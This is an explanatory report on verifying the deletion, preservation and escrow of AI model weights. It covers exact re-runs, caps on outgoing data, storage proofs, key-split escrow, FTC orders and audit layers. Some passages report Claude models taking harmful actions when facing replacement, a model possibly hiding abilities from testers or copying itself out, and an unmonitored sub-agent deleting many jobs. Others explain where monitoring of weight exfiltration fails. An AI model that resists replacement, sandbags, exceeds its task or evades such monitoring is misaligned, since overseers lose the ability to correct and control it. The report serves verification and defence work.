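Only the batch size changes while a service is running, and recording it takes one number per step. The exceptions were some routines for compressed models, which add partial results in whatever order those results are ready.

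Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the GPUs' rounding on ordinary processors, so a verifier doesn't need the same chips as the developer. The tests used Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Each layer of the model has two main parts, a feed-forward block and an attention block. For the feed-forward block, the program exactly matched the results of the A100, L40, L40S and H100. For the attention block, it matched all 71 million values compared on a text of 4,000 tokens.

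This approach is practical because the verifier checks only a sample. If 0.1 percent of the responses are false, 3,200 checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one. For typical responses from a large model, running that many checks a day would occupy at least a few dozen server processors. If the developer in the running example altered 0.1 percent of its responses, and each token in them carried the maximum of about 17 bits, it would need almost a year to send out the compressed model, with a 96 percent chance of being discovered each day.

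The emulator covers only NVIDIA GPUs. It doesn't yet handle mixture-of-experts models, which use a different subset of their weights for each token and include most frontier models. Nearly all the mixture-of-experts models tested gave identical results when re-run on the same GPUs, however. The experiments didn't cover training, where routines that add numbers in an unpredictable order are more common. A memory error can also cause a mismatch, so a mismatch doesn't prove theft. Exact matching doesn't prevent distillation, which works even when every answer matches.

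### A limit on outgoing data

A simpler defence is to cap the amount of data that can leave. The time needed to remove a file is its size divided by the rate:

| Outgoing rate | 1 TB model | 63 GB compressed copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 GB/s (a 10-gigabit link) | 13 minutes | 50 seconds |
| 1 MB/s | 12 days | 17.5 hours |
| 100 kB/s | 116 days | 7 days |
| 10 kB/s | 3.2 years | 73 days |
| 1 kB/s | 32 years | 2 years |

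The cap has to apply to the whole site. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of 10,000 servers that each leak a ten-thousandth of the weights, which is only 100 MB per server for this model.

Copying out the full model at 10 kB a second would take longer than most models stay ahead of their competitors, so the theft would hardly be worth the effort. But a verifier should plan for the compressed copy, and keeping it from leaving within three years requires a cap on outgoing traffic of about 0.7 kB a second. A training cluster might manage with so little if its staff worked on site, but a public service couldn't. Its answers alone take up 200 MB a second in the example, so its cap could apply only to traffic that a re-run can't explain.

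### What the taps miss

Someone who walks out with a 1 TB drive moves as much data in a minute as a 10 kB/s link does in three years. In the overview, Cankaya therefore assumes continuous monitoring of who enters and leaves, which devices they touch, the verifier's cabling and the outer boundary. Sensors would also detect radio and sound signals, which a machine can use to transmit data without a cable. Failed drives normally go back to the manufacturer, so they need a separate rule, and the safest would be to shred them on site.

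A tap also reveals nothing about a building the verifier doesn't know about. The gateway paper does not cover undeclared computing. A developer with a secret second cluster could train the same model there without any copy crossing the monitored boundary. A verifier can look for such sites through chip counts, staff interviews and intelligence.

No equipment can rule out copies made before monitoring began. Developers often build on a base model they finished months earlier, as OpenAI reportedly plans to do for its future GPT-6 models. If the verifier's record covers only the later stages of training, a copy of the base model may already be off-site, and the developer could rebuild from it after wiping everything on-site.

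## Escrow, and promises to preserve weights

A verifier may never be able to rule out that a copy of a model was taken off-site before monitoring began. An order to delete the model would then take it away from researchers, investigators and courts, while a developer that cheated would still have it. This is one of several reasons to consider keeping a model under guard instead of destroying it. One large developer has already promised to keep its weights.

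### Reasons to keep a retired model

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of models it uses significantly inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It still retires old models because the cost of keeping them available rises roughly in proportion to their number, but storing their weights is cheap.

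Anthropic gives four reasons for its promise to preserve weights. Some users value a particular model even after a better one appears, and researchers want to compare old models with new ones. In tests, some Claude models that faced replacement and had no other way to object took harmful actions, and Anthropic hopes that gentler retirement will make this less likely. The fourth reason, which it calls the most speculative, is that models may have preferences or experiences that matter morally. Anthropic therefore also interviews each model at retirement and records its preferences, but does not promise to act on them.

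Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full process. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* (2026), the company retired it on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users, and to other developers on request. A "retired" model may therefore still be in use. Anthropic has not promised to keep later models available after retirement.

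The original announcement listed no exceptions. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic adds that it might delete weights in extreme cases, for example if the law required it. It also says it will try to preserve them even if the company ceases to exist, which would probably mean giving them to someone else. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* (2025) that the promise went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs.

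It is much less clear whether preservation helps the models themselves. The essay *Model weight preservation* compares it to storing a person's DNA, which would not help that person survive. If what matters morally is a particular conversation, or the model as it runs on particular hardware, one stored file may preserve very little of it. The essay still supports the promise, mainly as a precedent for avoiding irreversible actions.

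A separate reason to keep weights after an accident is that investigators who want to know why a model deceived its users need to run it again and see how it responds to different prompts. Logs record only what the model did the first time. For instance, OpenAI planned to investigate why GPT-6.1 Astra had got worse, which would have been difficult without the weights.

### When a court forbids deletion

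Courts can also require a company to keep data it would rather delete. When news publishers sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, Magistrate Judge Wang (2025) ordered the company on 13 May to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*). The order applied even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it. In January she had refused the publishers' request to preserve everything, but asked whether OpenAI could set aside the chats that users wanted deleted. She noted in May that the company had still not said whether it would do so without an order.

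OpenAI (2025) objected the next day that the order made it disregard legal, contractual and ethical commitments to hundreds of millions of people and organisations. Wang refused to reconsider, and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that the district judge, Sidney Stein, also ruled against the company on 26 June. Stein thought it reasonable to infer that some users would delete chats because they had used the model to infringe copyright.

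*New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, 2025) describes how the two sides later negotiated an end to the order. OpenAI's duty to save new logs ended on 26 September, after about four and a half months, except for some accounts listed in the agreement. It still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

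The order concerned chat logs, but a court could presumably treat weights as evidence too, for example if publishers claimed that a model had memorised their articles. The logs also matter to a verifier because they could be used to train another model to imitate the original (distillation). A company that had promised in good faith to delete a model and its outputs could be legally required to keep the outputs.

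### Reasons to destroy a dangerous model

Häggström (2025), in *On model weight preservation*, accepts most of Anthropic's reasons for promising to preserve model weights but still thinks it should not have made the promise. He rejects only the argument about models that resist shutdown. He writes that if a company has to adopt a policy to avoid provoking its own AI, it should not have built that AI.

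He objects mainly because safety testing can miss a model's abilities. Users keep finding new ones for months after release, and a capable model might hide some from its testers. A company could therefore discover that a model already in service is extremely good at designing biological weapons. It would have to shut the model down quickly, and if it kept the weights, an outsider might steal them or the AI might copy itself out. Häggström considers this situation plausible enough to rule out an unconditional promise to preserve weights.

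Anthropic's own policy allowed for something similar when the company made the promise. Under version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic would delete a model's weights if the model needed stricter security than the company could immediately provide and no temporary substitute was good enough. Anthropic expected this to happen rarely, and it replaced that version with a complete rewrite in February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The essay on weight preservation describes Häggström's worry as fairly compelling and adds that a promise with safety exceptions is more believable than an absolute one.

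The risk of theft depends on how the company stores the weights and for how long. One encrypted drive in a vault is much harder to steal from than 1,000 servers connected to the internet, but even a 1 percent chance of theft each year would add up to about 2 percent over two years and 26 percent over thirty. A reader of Häggström's essay suggested keeping a dangerous model offline in a high-security facility, where researchers could study it until a fixed date for permanent deletion. That would keep most of the research value, since researchers would probably learn the most in the first few years.

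### Proving that a file still exists

A promise to preserve weights is much easier to check than a promise to delete them. The hash test with a fresh random number, described earlier, would work, but the verifier would need its own copy of the file to check the answer, and the developer would have to read the whole file for each test.

Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, in *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, avoid both problems. Their method lets a customer check that a storage company still has a file without downloading it. They use a heavier kind of arithmetic, but a simpler version works as follows:

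1. Before handing over the file, the customer divides it into blocks and treats each block as a number bᵢ. It calculates a tag for each block, tᵢ = rᵢ + αbᵢ (mod p), where p is a large prime, α is a secret number and rᵢ is a random-looking number that only the customer can calculate.
2. The storage company keeps the blocks and the tags. The customer keeps only a short secret key.
3. To check, the customer picks some blocks at random and sends a random multiplier vᵢ for each.
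4. The company returns two numbers, μ = Σvᵢbᵢ and τ = Σvᵢtᵢ (both mod p).
5. The customer checks that τ = Σvᵢrᵢ + αμ (mod p).

For example, suppose p = 97 and α = 5. Blocks 1 and 3 have the values 12 and 7, with r₁ = 40 and r₃ = 63, so their tags are 3 and 1. If the customer sends the multipliers 2 and 9, the company answers μ = 2·12 + 9·7 = 87 and τ = 2·3 + 9·1 = 15. The customer calculates 2·40 + 9·63 + 5·87 = 1,082, which leaves a remainder of 15 when divided by 97, matching τ. A company that had lost block 3 could guess a value for μ, but it could not work out the matching τ without knowing α.

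The customer needs to check only a sample. If 1 percent of a 10,000-block file is missing, checking 460 random blocks will detect the loss with more than 99 percent probability, and Ateniese and colleagues note that the number of blocks needed doesn't grow with the file. For a 1 TB model in 4-kilobyte blocks, the developer would read less than 2 MB per check.

A sample could easily miss the loss of a few blocks. Storing the file with an error-correcting code adds enough redundancy to rebuild a small number of missing blocks. The sample then only needs to catch damage too large to repair, which it almost certainly will. In one set of experiments, this cut the chance of a successful attack from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 billion. Proofs of retrievability, which Juels and Kaliski introduced in 2007, similarly aim to show that the whole file can be recovered.

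### Applying the proofs to weights

A 2026 proposal would have AI companies use such proofs for retired models. A company would register a fingerprint of the weights when it archived them, then regularly publish a short proof that it still had the matching file. The proposal puts the cost of storing a model of several terabytes at about $10,000 over thirty years, including spare copies. Unlike escrow, the scheme creates no new copies that could be stolen.

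In ordinary cloud storage, a customer makes the tags before giving its file to a company it distrusts. An AI developer, however, both owns the file and stores it. If the developer made the tags, it would know α and could keep answering challenges after deleting the file. An auditor therefore has to make the tags, on a machine that the developer can't read.

A hash tree removes the need for the secret. The developer hashes every block, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains, which it publishes. When challenged, it reveals the chosen blocks and the roughly 28 hashes that connect each one to the published value, and anyone can check them. To avoid revealing pieces of the weights, the developer would encrypt the file first. But it could then pass every check after losing the decryption key, so it would also have to show that it still had the key.

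Neither version shows that the file is a model. The proposal acknowledges that a company could register a file of zeros and keep it forever. An auditor has to link the fingerprint to the real model, and the proposal suggests that auditors who already have access for safety testing could do this. This would be simplest when the model enters service. The auditor could load the registered file, regenerate a random sample of logged answers and check that they match. Years later, the check would depend on whether the company had kept good records.

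With an honest fingerprint, a correct answer to a retention challenge shows that a copy of the weights exists, which is all that a promise to preserve them requires. But no number of memory wipes can show that every copy is gone. A developer could wipe all 1,000 serving machines in front of the verifier and answer retention challenges that same afternoon from a drive stored elsewhere.

### From software escrow to weight escrow

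Escrow is a compromise between keeping a model and destroying it. Businesses have long used it for software. A hospital that depends on a small company's program may worry about losing support for it. The company therefore deposits the source code with a neutral agent, who releases it to the hospital if certain events occur, such as bankruptcy or the end of support. A careful agent also tests the deposit, because code that doesn't compile is no use to the customer.

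Codekeeper, which sells escrow for AI models, says that standard software escrow was not designed to store, verify or release model weights. This is a sales argument, but the two kinds of escrow do have different purposes. The hospital wants to be sure of getting a copy, so an early release does it little harm. With a withdrawn model, the main danger is an improper release, so the agent must be unable to open the deposit alone.

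The usual solution is to encrypt the weights, store the encrypted file in one place and split the key among several holders, as described earlier. The agreement has to settle who may request a release, who decides, where the model may run, what happens afterwards and when the escrow ends. Encryption keys do not expire by themselves, so the holders have to destroy their shares on the end date. They could program the devices that hold the shares to delete them automatically unless the holders agree to an extension, so that a holder who forgot or stalled would not delay deletion.

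### An arrangement for the running example

Suppose the developer with the shelved 1 TB model agrees to an escrow of two years. It could work like this:

1. The auditor re-runs a sample of the model's logged answers, using the file that the developer wants to deposit, to confirm that it is the model that was in service.
2. On an isolated machine, the parties encrypt that file with a new AES-256 key and split the key into four shares, any three of which can recover it. The developer, its national regulator, an auditor in a second country and a trustee in a third each take one share away in person, inside an HSM.
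3. Two archive companies each store an encrypted copy on drives that are not connected to any network.
4. The developer wipes the isolated machine, its own stores and the 1,000 serving machines, and the verifier checks each wipe.
5. Every three months, the archives prove that they still have the file, and each HSM signs a statement that it still holds its share.

The holders agree on these terms:

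| Event | Who must agree | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation of an incident | Any three holders | The model runs in a sealed room, and investigators take away only results that the holders have reviewed |
| Return to service | The developer, the regulator and one other holder | The key goes only to attested machines |
| Court order to preserve the model | Nobody | The end date moves, but the weights stay encrypted |
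| One holder closes or withdraws | The other three | They issue new shares to a new group of four and destroy the old ones |
| Two years pass | Nobody, unless three holders sign one extension of six months | All four destroy their shares, and the archives shred the drives |

The mathematics controls only how many shares are needed, so any three holders could put the model back into service without the regulator, whatever the agreement says, unless the HSMs are programmed to refuse. When a holder is replaced, three holders can create a new set of shares without assembling the key, but three old shares would still open the file, so every old share must be destroyed.

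Each release also weakens the arrangement, because the machine in the sealed room then has both the key and the readable weights in memory. The holders would need to watch it being wiped and its disks shredded afterwards.

### Testing the arrangement

**Collusion.** Opening the file takes three shares, so the developer can open it at any time with two corrupt partners. With only one, it has two shares, which reveal nothing about the key. After the end date, the developer can still recover the key if it and at least two other holders secretly kept copies of their shares. The developer also runs a risk, because the other three holders could open its model without its consent.

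A thief needs an encrypted drive and three shares from institutions in at least two countries. If each share had an independent 5 percent chance of being stolen during the two years, the chance of three or more being stolen would be about 1 in 2,000, compared with 1 in 20 for a single holder. The chances are not independent if all four holders use the same make of HSM, since one flaw could expose every share. They should therefore buy from different makers. Accidental loss of the model is more likely than theft. If each holder had a 5 percent chance of losing its share, and nobody replaced lost shares, there would be a 1.4 percent chance of losing at least two, which would make the model unrecoverable.

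**Coercion.** The developer's government could compel the developer and the regulator to hand over their two shares, but it would need another government's help to get a third. If the auditor were based in the same country, the government could open the file alone. A treaty partner would therefore probably insist on choosing the trustee itself.

A court in the developer's country might also try to stop the destruction by ordering the developer and the regulator to keep their shares. But if the auditor and the trustee destroyed theirs, only two would remain and the key would be lost. The developer might then face penalties for destroying evidence, so the terms let a preservation order move the end date. This protects the developer but leaves the treaty partner worse off, because a friendly court could keep the model in existence for years. The OpenAI order shows that the delay could be long,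 since the company still had to keep the old logs after its duty to save new ones had ended. The agreement could at least require the developer to tell every holder about such an order at once, and let the partner withdraw if the order lasted more than a year.

**A secret second copy.** Escrow does not protect against a readable copy that the developer set aside before the first step, but it gives the developer less reason to keep one. A company that fears losing a model for good may be tempted to hide a copy, and escrow gives it a lawful way to get the model back.

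The escrowed copy could also help expose a hidden one, but only until the two years are up. If a new product from the developer behaved suspiciously like the withdrawn model, three holders could release the original for comparison. Investigators could give both models the same unusual prompts and look for the same mistakes. A strong match would justify an inspection but would not be proof, since the developer might have trained the new model on the old one's logs.

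## Auditors, inspectors and court orders

Every technical test can miss a hidden copy, so a verifier also has to rely on people it can question and on penalties for lying. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, already does this. It has ordered several companies to destroy models built from improperly obtained data.

### Orders to delete a model

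The FTC first used this remedy in 2019, against the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Mintz (2024), a law firm, quotes the duty to delete "any algorithms or equations" that came from illegally collected Facebook data. The settlement with Everalbum in January 2021 set out the duty more fully. Everalbum ran a photo app called Ever and had used its users' pictures to develop face-recognition models. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave the company three deadlines:

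- 30 days to delete the photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts
- 90 days to delete the face embeddings (numerical descriptions of faces) of users who had not expressly consented to them
- 90 days to delete any models or algorithms developed "in whole or in part" from the users' biometric data

After each deletion, the company had to send the FTC a written statement, sworn under penalty of perjury, that it had finished.

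The phrase "in whole or in part" is broad enough that it would cover a forgotten checkpoint or a fine-tuned version as well as the model in service. But Everalbum could keep the photos of its remaining users and, if they consented, train a new model on them. LexBlog, a network of legal blogs, noted that a large company could collect new data and rebuild its models within days or weeks. A frontier model would take longer, but these orders don't require a company to show that it can't rebuild what it deleted.

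The order doesn't require anyone outside Everalbum to check the deletion technically, and it doesn't require hashes, a list of models or an inspector. The FTC may demand further sworn reports and records at ten days' notice, interview anyone at the company who agrees to talk, and send staff posing as customers. It can also use its ordinary powers to compel evidence. According to the law firm Weil, the company's reporting duties last 20 years. These powers help an investigator who already suspects something, but they wouldn't alert anyone to a copy kept on a hidden drive.

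The order also covers conflicts between a duty to delete and a duty to preserve, like the one OpenAI faced when a court made it preserve chats. Everalbum could keep a model that another law or court required it to keep, but it had to tell the FTC what it had kept and why. Once that requirement ended, it had 30 days to delete the model and confirm the deletion in another sworn statement.

In 2022 the FTC used nearly the same terms for Kurbo, a weight-management app that WW (formerly Weight Watchers) marketed to children as young as eight. *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022) quotes a 90-day deadline, another sworn statement, and a definition that covers any model developed even partly from the children's data. The FTC reports that a federal court approved the order on 3 March 2022. In December 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had to delete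 customers' images and the face-recognition algorithms developed from them, and tell third parties to do the same. That clause matters for AI developers because their weights are often stored on a cloud partner's machines.

The FTC may now order the deletion of data and algorithms less often. Law360 quotes Commissioner Mark Meador as saying in 2026 that people see such deletion as "the more extreme measures", although he kept all options open. A later commission can also cancel an earlier one's orders. Alston & Bird's *FTC Reverses Rytr Consent Order Amid Push for Federal AI Standards* describes how the FTC set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service, in December 2025. That case concerned fake reviews, not the deletion of a model, but a verifier that relies on 20 years of reporting under an FTC order should allow for the possibility that the order will be cancelled after a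 change of government.

### Certificates and proofs

A certificate is a signed statement that something happened, so its value depends on the signer's honesty and on how much the signer could see. Everalbum's sworn statement was a certificate from the party under suspicion. An independent auditor's certificate is better, but it is no stronger than the evidence it is based on. A proof is evidence that a dishonest developer could produce only by luck, if at all, such as a correct answer to a memory-wipe challenge.

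An auditor at the developer with 1,004 copies would probably start with the inventory. Finding listed devices on the shelf shows that they exist, but it matters more here to pick devices from the shelf and look for them on the list, which tests whether the list is complete. Suppose the site has 10,000 storage devices and the auditor finds all of a random 300 on the list. If 1 percent were undeclared, the chance of this result would be 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. The auditor can therefore be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 100 devices are undeclared, but a single device can hold the whole model. Purchase records and delivery notes may reveal devices that the developer has moved elsewhere, but not devices that somebody paid for privately.

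Auditors also test controls, the routine procedures meant to prevent mistakes or theft, by sampling records. If two people must approve each use of the weights, the auditor might examine 60 past requests. If all 60 have both approvals, the auditor can be about 95 percent confident that the failure rate is no higher than 5 percent. Sampling works well for finding carelessness, which leaves errors scattered through the records, but badly for finding a deliberate breach, because someone who copies the weights in secret won't file a request for the auditor to sample.

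Access logs can miss activity even at an honest company. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report, describes an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log. The employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started sub-agents that were also unmonitored, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff noticed only because of the deletion. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete just its own jobs, but has no record that could confirm it. If the sub-agent had copied a file instead, perhaps nobody would have noticed, because nothing would have gone missing.

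Witnessed destruction is the most reliable of these methods but covers the least. An auditor who checks the file's hash, notes the drive's serial number and watches the drive being shredded can confidently certify that this copy is gone. If the auditor also attended the key ceremony, the finding would extend to the files encrypted under that key.

Bayes' rule, applied earlier to the destruction of a key, also measures what a full audit is worth. Let d be the chance that the audit would have found a hidden copy if one existed, and suppose the verifier started with a 10 percent suspicion. After a clean audit, its suspicion should be

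0.1(1 − d) / (0.1(1 − d) + 0.9)

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a developer kept another copy, and an audit would find that copy with probability d. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls to about 5 percent for d = 0.5 and about 1 percent for d = 0.9. If an executive took a drive home before the auditor was hired, d is close to zero and the chance stays near 10 percent. A careful auditor would therefore report which places and records it examined and that it found no sign of another copy there, rather than certify that no copy exists.

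Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the US research organisation RAND, compare human auditors with fixed software tests and AI agents. A human can follow up a discrepancy but may also remember trade secrets. A fixed test exposes few secrets, but its designers must anticipate every way of cheating. An AI auditor could follow up and then have its memory wiped, though Baker and colleagues don't know when such systems will be reliable enough. They add that a developer may trust a third-party verifier more than a rival state, but that a third party lacks a major state's intelligence services.

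### How well developers guard their weights

Someone who steals the weights can also keep a copy. RAND grades the protection of weights on a five-level scale. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 3 criminal groups, and level 5 most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments put both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. The rating is second-hand. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* says the newspaper cited two unnamed people familiar with the matter and Reuters could not confirm the story. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said on the record that neither is "even fully at Rand SL-3" (Free Press Journal, 2026). According to Protothema, Anthropic replied that defending against states needs more investment and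 government help, and OpenAI called model security one of its main priorities.

In May 2025 Anthropic described its new protections for weights as a defence against non-state attackers. According to rud.is, Anthropic's August 2026 report still excluded sophisticated insiders and state attackers with novel exploits, and stated that no frontier developer could yet stop them. The report lists ten controls, including caps on outgoing data and two-person approval for access to weights. A verifier would want the records from both of these, but Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten controls and did not identify which six.

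Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on promises they made to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024. For the promise to protect model weights, the researchers looked for evidence of cybersecurity practices, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. The average score was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft shared the top score of 66.7 percent, and only Anthropic had disclosed an insider-threat programme.

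These scores measure what companies had published by the end of 2024, not how secure they were. Some of the 16 companies barely develop models, and a company may have good reasons not to disclose its defences. But the researchers note that each of the three criteria had been publicly met by at least one company, so the others could probably disclose more without helping thieves. A company that scores zero has published nothing on these criteria for a verifier to check.

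Weak security undermines even a sincere developer's promise that no copy exists. Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a foreign intelligence service copied the weights while the 1,000 machines were serving the model. Inspecting the developer cannot bring the chance that a copy exists below 10 percent. The promise can still be true as worded, because a stolen copy is not "under our control", but that will do little to reassure a government worried about the model itself. The government may even hesitate to order deletion, because that could leave the thief with the only copy.

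Poor security also gives a dishonest developer an excuse. If the withdrawn model turns up at a friendly firm abroad, the developer can blame hackers, and this is easier to believe when outsiders rate the developer's security below level 3. A verifier should therefore agree in advance who bears the burden of proof if a copy reappears.

### RAND's six layers

Baker and colleagues wrote their paper for agreements on large-scale computing, by which they mean thousands of AI chips running for months. They propose six largely independent layers of detection, so that a violator who evades one may still be caught by another. The table gives the main weakness they find in each layer, then how that layer would apply to a hidden copy of weights, a problem they did not set out to solve.

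| Layer | How it works | Main weakness | Use against a hidden copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips log what they run for confidential analysis | Verifier may distrust the suppliers; old chips may need replacing | Could reveal the model running on a declared chip |
| Network taps | Devices record a sample of the traffic between chips, and analysts compare it with declared work | Strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Could reveal the model running on a tapped cluster |
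| Analog sensors | Power readings show how much computing took place, and secured chips re-run parts of the declared work | Imprecise; methods unfinished | Would probably miss a few GPUs |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations safely | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are | Could expose a copy on an unplugged drive |
| Interviews | Verifiers question staff and compare their answers | Accomplices may lie well | Could expose a copy on an unplugged drive |
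| National intelligence | States collect evidence through agents, intercepted signals and hacking | Adversarial; hard for other countries to confirm | Could expose a copy at an undeclared site |

The three technical layers detect computation, so, like an inventory of chips, they are better suited to verifying a ban on training than to finding a stored file. Baker and colleagues recommend off-chip devices mainly for agreements that can tolerate a small undeclared share of computing, and they expect that cheaters could get around the technical layers until much more research is done.

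The other three layers rely on people, and work whether or not the copy is in use. For a whistleblower programme, Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees confidentially read some of what their employer has declared, so that they can recognise false declarations. Staff would meet the verifier regularly in person, which makes it harder for the employer to silence them, and could report anonymously and earn rewards. Interviews are meant to get information from people who did not intend to reveal it, whereas the Everalbum order lets the FTC interview only people who agree to it. To protect trade secrets, the two sides would agree on a narrow list of questions. Baker and colleagues note that better lie detectors would help, but advise against developing them because governments could abuse them.

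Intelligence services can investigate without the developer's cooperation. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national intelligence services rather than its own inspections. Smaller states could rely on larger ones to some extent, since the United States and China each have a strong interest in catching the other's violations. However, a service may be unable to show its evidence without exposing its source, and third countries then have to take its word.

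All these methods work better when many people know the secret. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta listed 529 for Llama 3 and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. If each person who knew of a violation had an independent 2 percent chance of revealing it in a given year, the chance of a leak that year would be 99.8 percent with 300 people but 5.9 percent with three. Hiding a drive might take only one person. The real chance for a small group is probably lower, because a violator would choose accomplices it trusts and watch them closely. Using the copy in a product would involve more people, so a verifier is more likely to catch a developer that profits from a hidden copy than one that only stores it.

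Baker and colleagues warn that automation may weaken these layers by reducing the number of people involved. If AI agents do most of a developer's engineering, fewer employees will know where the files are.

### Outside auditors in the 2026 pledges and laws

Several initiatives in 2026 would give outsiders a larger role inside AI companies, but it is unclear whether any covers deletion. The Associated Press reported in September that President Trump and six technology companies had signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Internal controls could cover who has access to the weights, so an auditor might be able to report on custody. The terms of the auditor's appointment would determine whether it could also demand a witnessed deletion, and no law would compel a company to agree.

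Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and OpenAI promised to match it. In December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, also called for independent evaluators to have access to developers' internal systems. Daily Sabah describes their purpose as assessing what the models can do and how well the safety measures work, which is different from tracing copies. An evaluator on site from the first day of training could still become a valuable witness if the job also covered storage logs, backups and the movement of drives.

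Illinois's SB 315 is a state measure on outside audits, but an auditor who checks whether a company follows its own safety plan can examine deletion only if the plan or the statute requires it. For federal law, Anthropic (2026) has proposed that developers publish safety frameworks and a risk report at least every six months. These reports would help outsiders judge a company's security. A regulator that wants proof of deletion should write that requirement into the law, along with a right to inspect storage and keep samples of the evidence.

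### When hiding a copy does not pay

Auditors and whistleblowers don't have to catch every violation to be useful. They can also make a violation a bad bet. If G is what a developer gains by keeping a copy, p is the probability that someone detects it, and F is the penalty, then keeping it does not pay when

p × F > G

If cheating gains a developer $100 million and the penalty is $1 billion, the probability of detection, p, must exceed 10 percent to deter a developer that cares only about money. At 5 percent, it expects a net gain of $50 million, and at 20 percent it expects a net loss of $100 million. If the authorities also confiscate the gain, the condition becomes p > G/(G + F), which lowers the threshold to 9.1 percent. In the whistleblower example, the risk of exposure in the first year would be below both thresholds with three accomplices, but would rise to 11.4 percent with six.

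Actual penalties for keeping a model have been far below $1 billion. Everalbum paid no fine, and according to the Justice Department, WW and Kurbo paid $1.5 million for their original offence. A fine of that size would not deter a company that stood to gain $100 million, even if detection were certain. A company that broke its order could face further penalties for each violation, but a regulator that relies on deterrence should state the amount in advance.

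The formula also assumes that a guilty verdict is always correct. If an honest developer has a probability a of being wrongly found guilty, it expects to lose a × F even when it complies. This weakens its incentive to comply, and the condition becomes (p − a) × F > G. If a is 3 percent, p must exceed 13 percent.

Nobody knows the chance of detecting a hidden copy, since undetected copies don't appear in any statistics. Deterrence depends on the developer's own estimate of that chance, and a confident developer may guess low. Slow detection also weakens deterrence. If the chance of detection is 2 percent a year, the cumulative chance passes 10 percent only in the sixth year, by which time the developer may have earned most of the gain and the managers responsible may have left.

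The penalty also has to be believable. A start-up can't pay a $1 billion fine, and a government may be reluctant to bankrupt a company that it regards as a national asset. No court can reliably collect a fine from a state, so in an agreement between states the penalty F has to be something like sanctions or the collapse of the treaty, and the gain G may be a military advantage that no penalty outweighs. A state could keep a copy only as insurance against cheating by the other side, and would then value the copy more as its trust in the agreement fell.

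Deterrence has no effect on a copy that the developer doesn't know about, such as a stolen one or a forgotten backup. Deterring a company also requires deterring the people who make its decisions. The FTC's sworn statement does this better than a large fine, because the executive who signs it personally risks prosecution if it is false. A treaty or licence could require the same statement from the head of security and the engineers who run the storage systems, who are more likely to know whether it is true.
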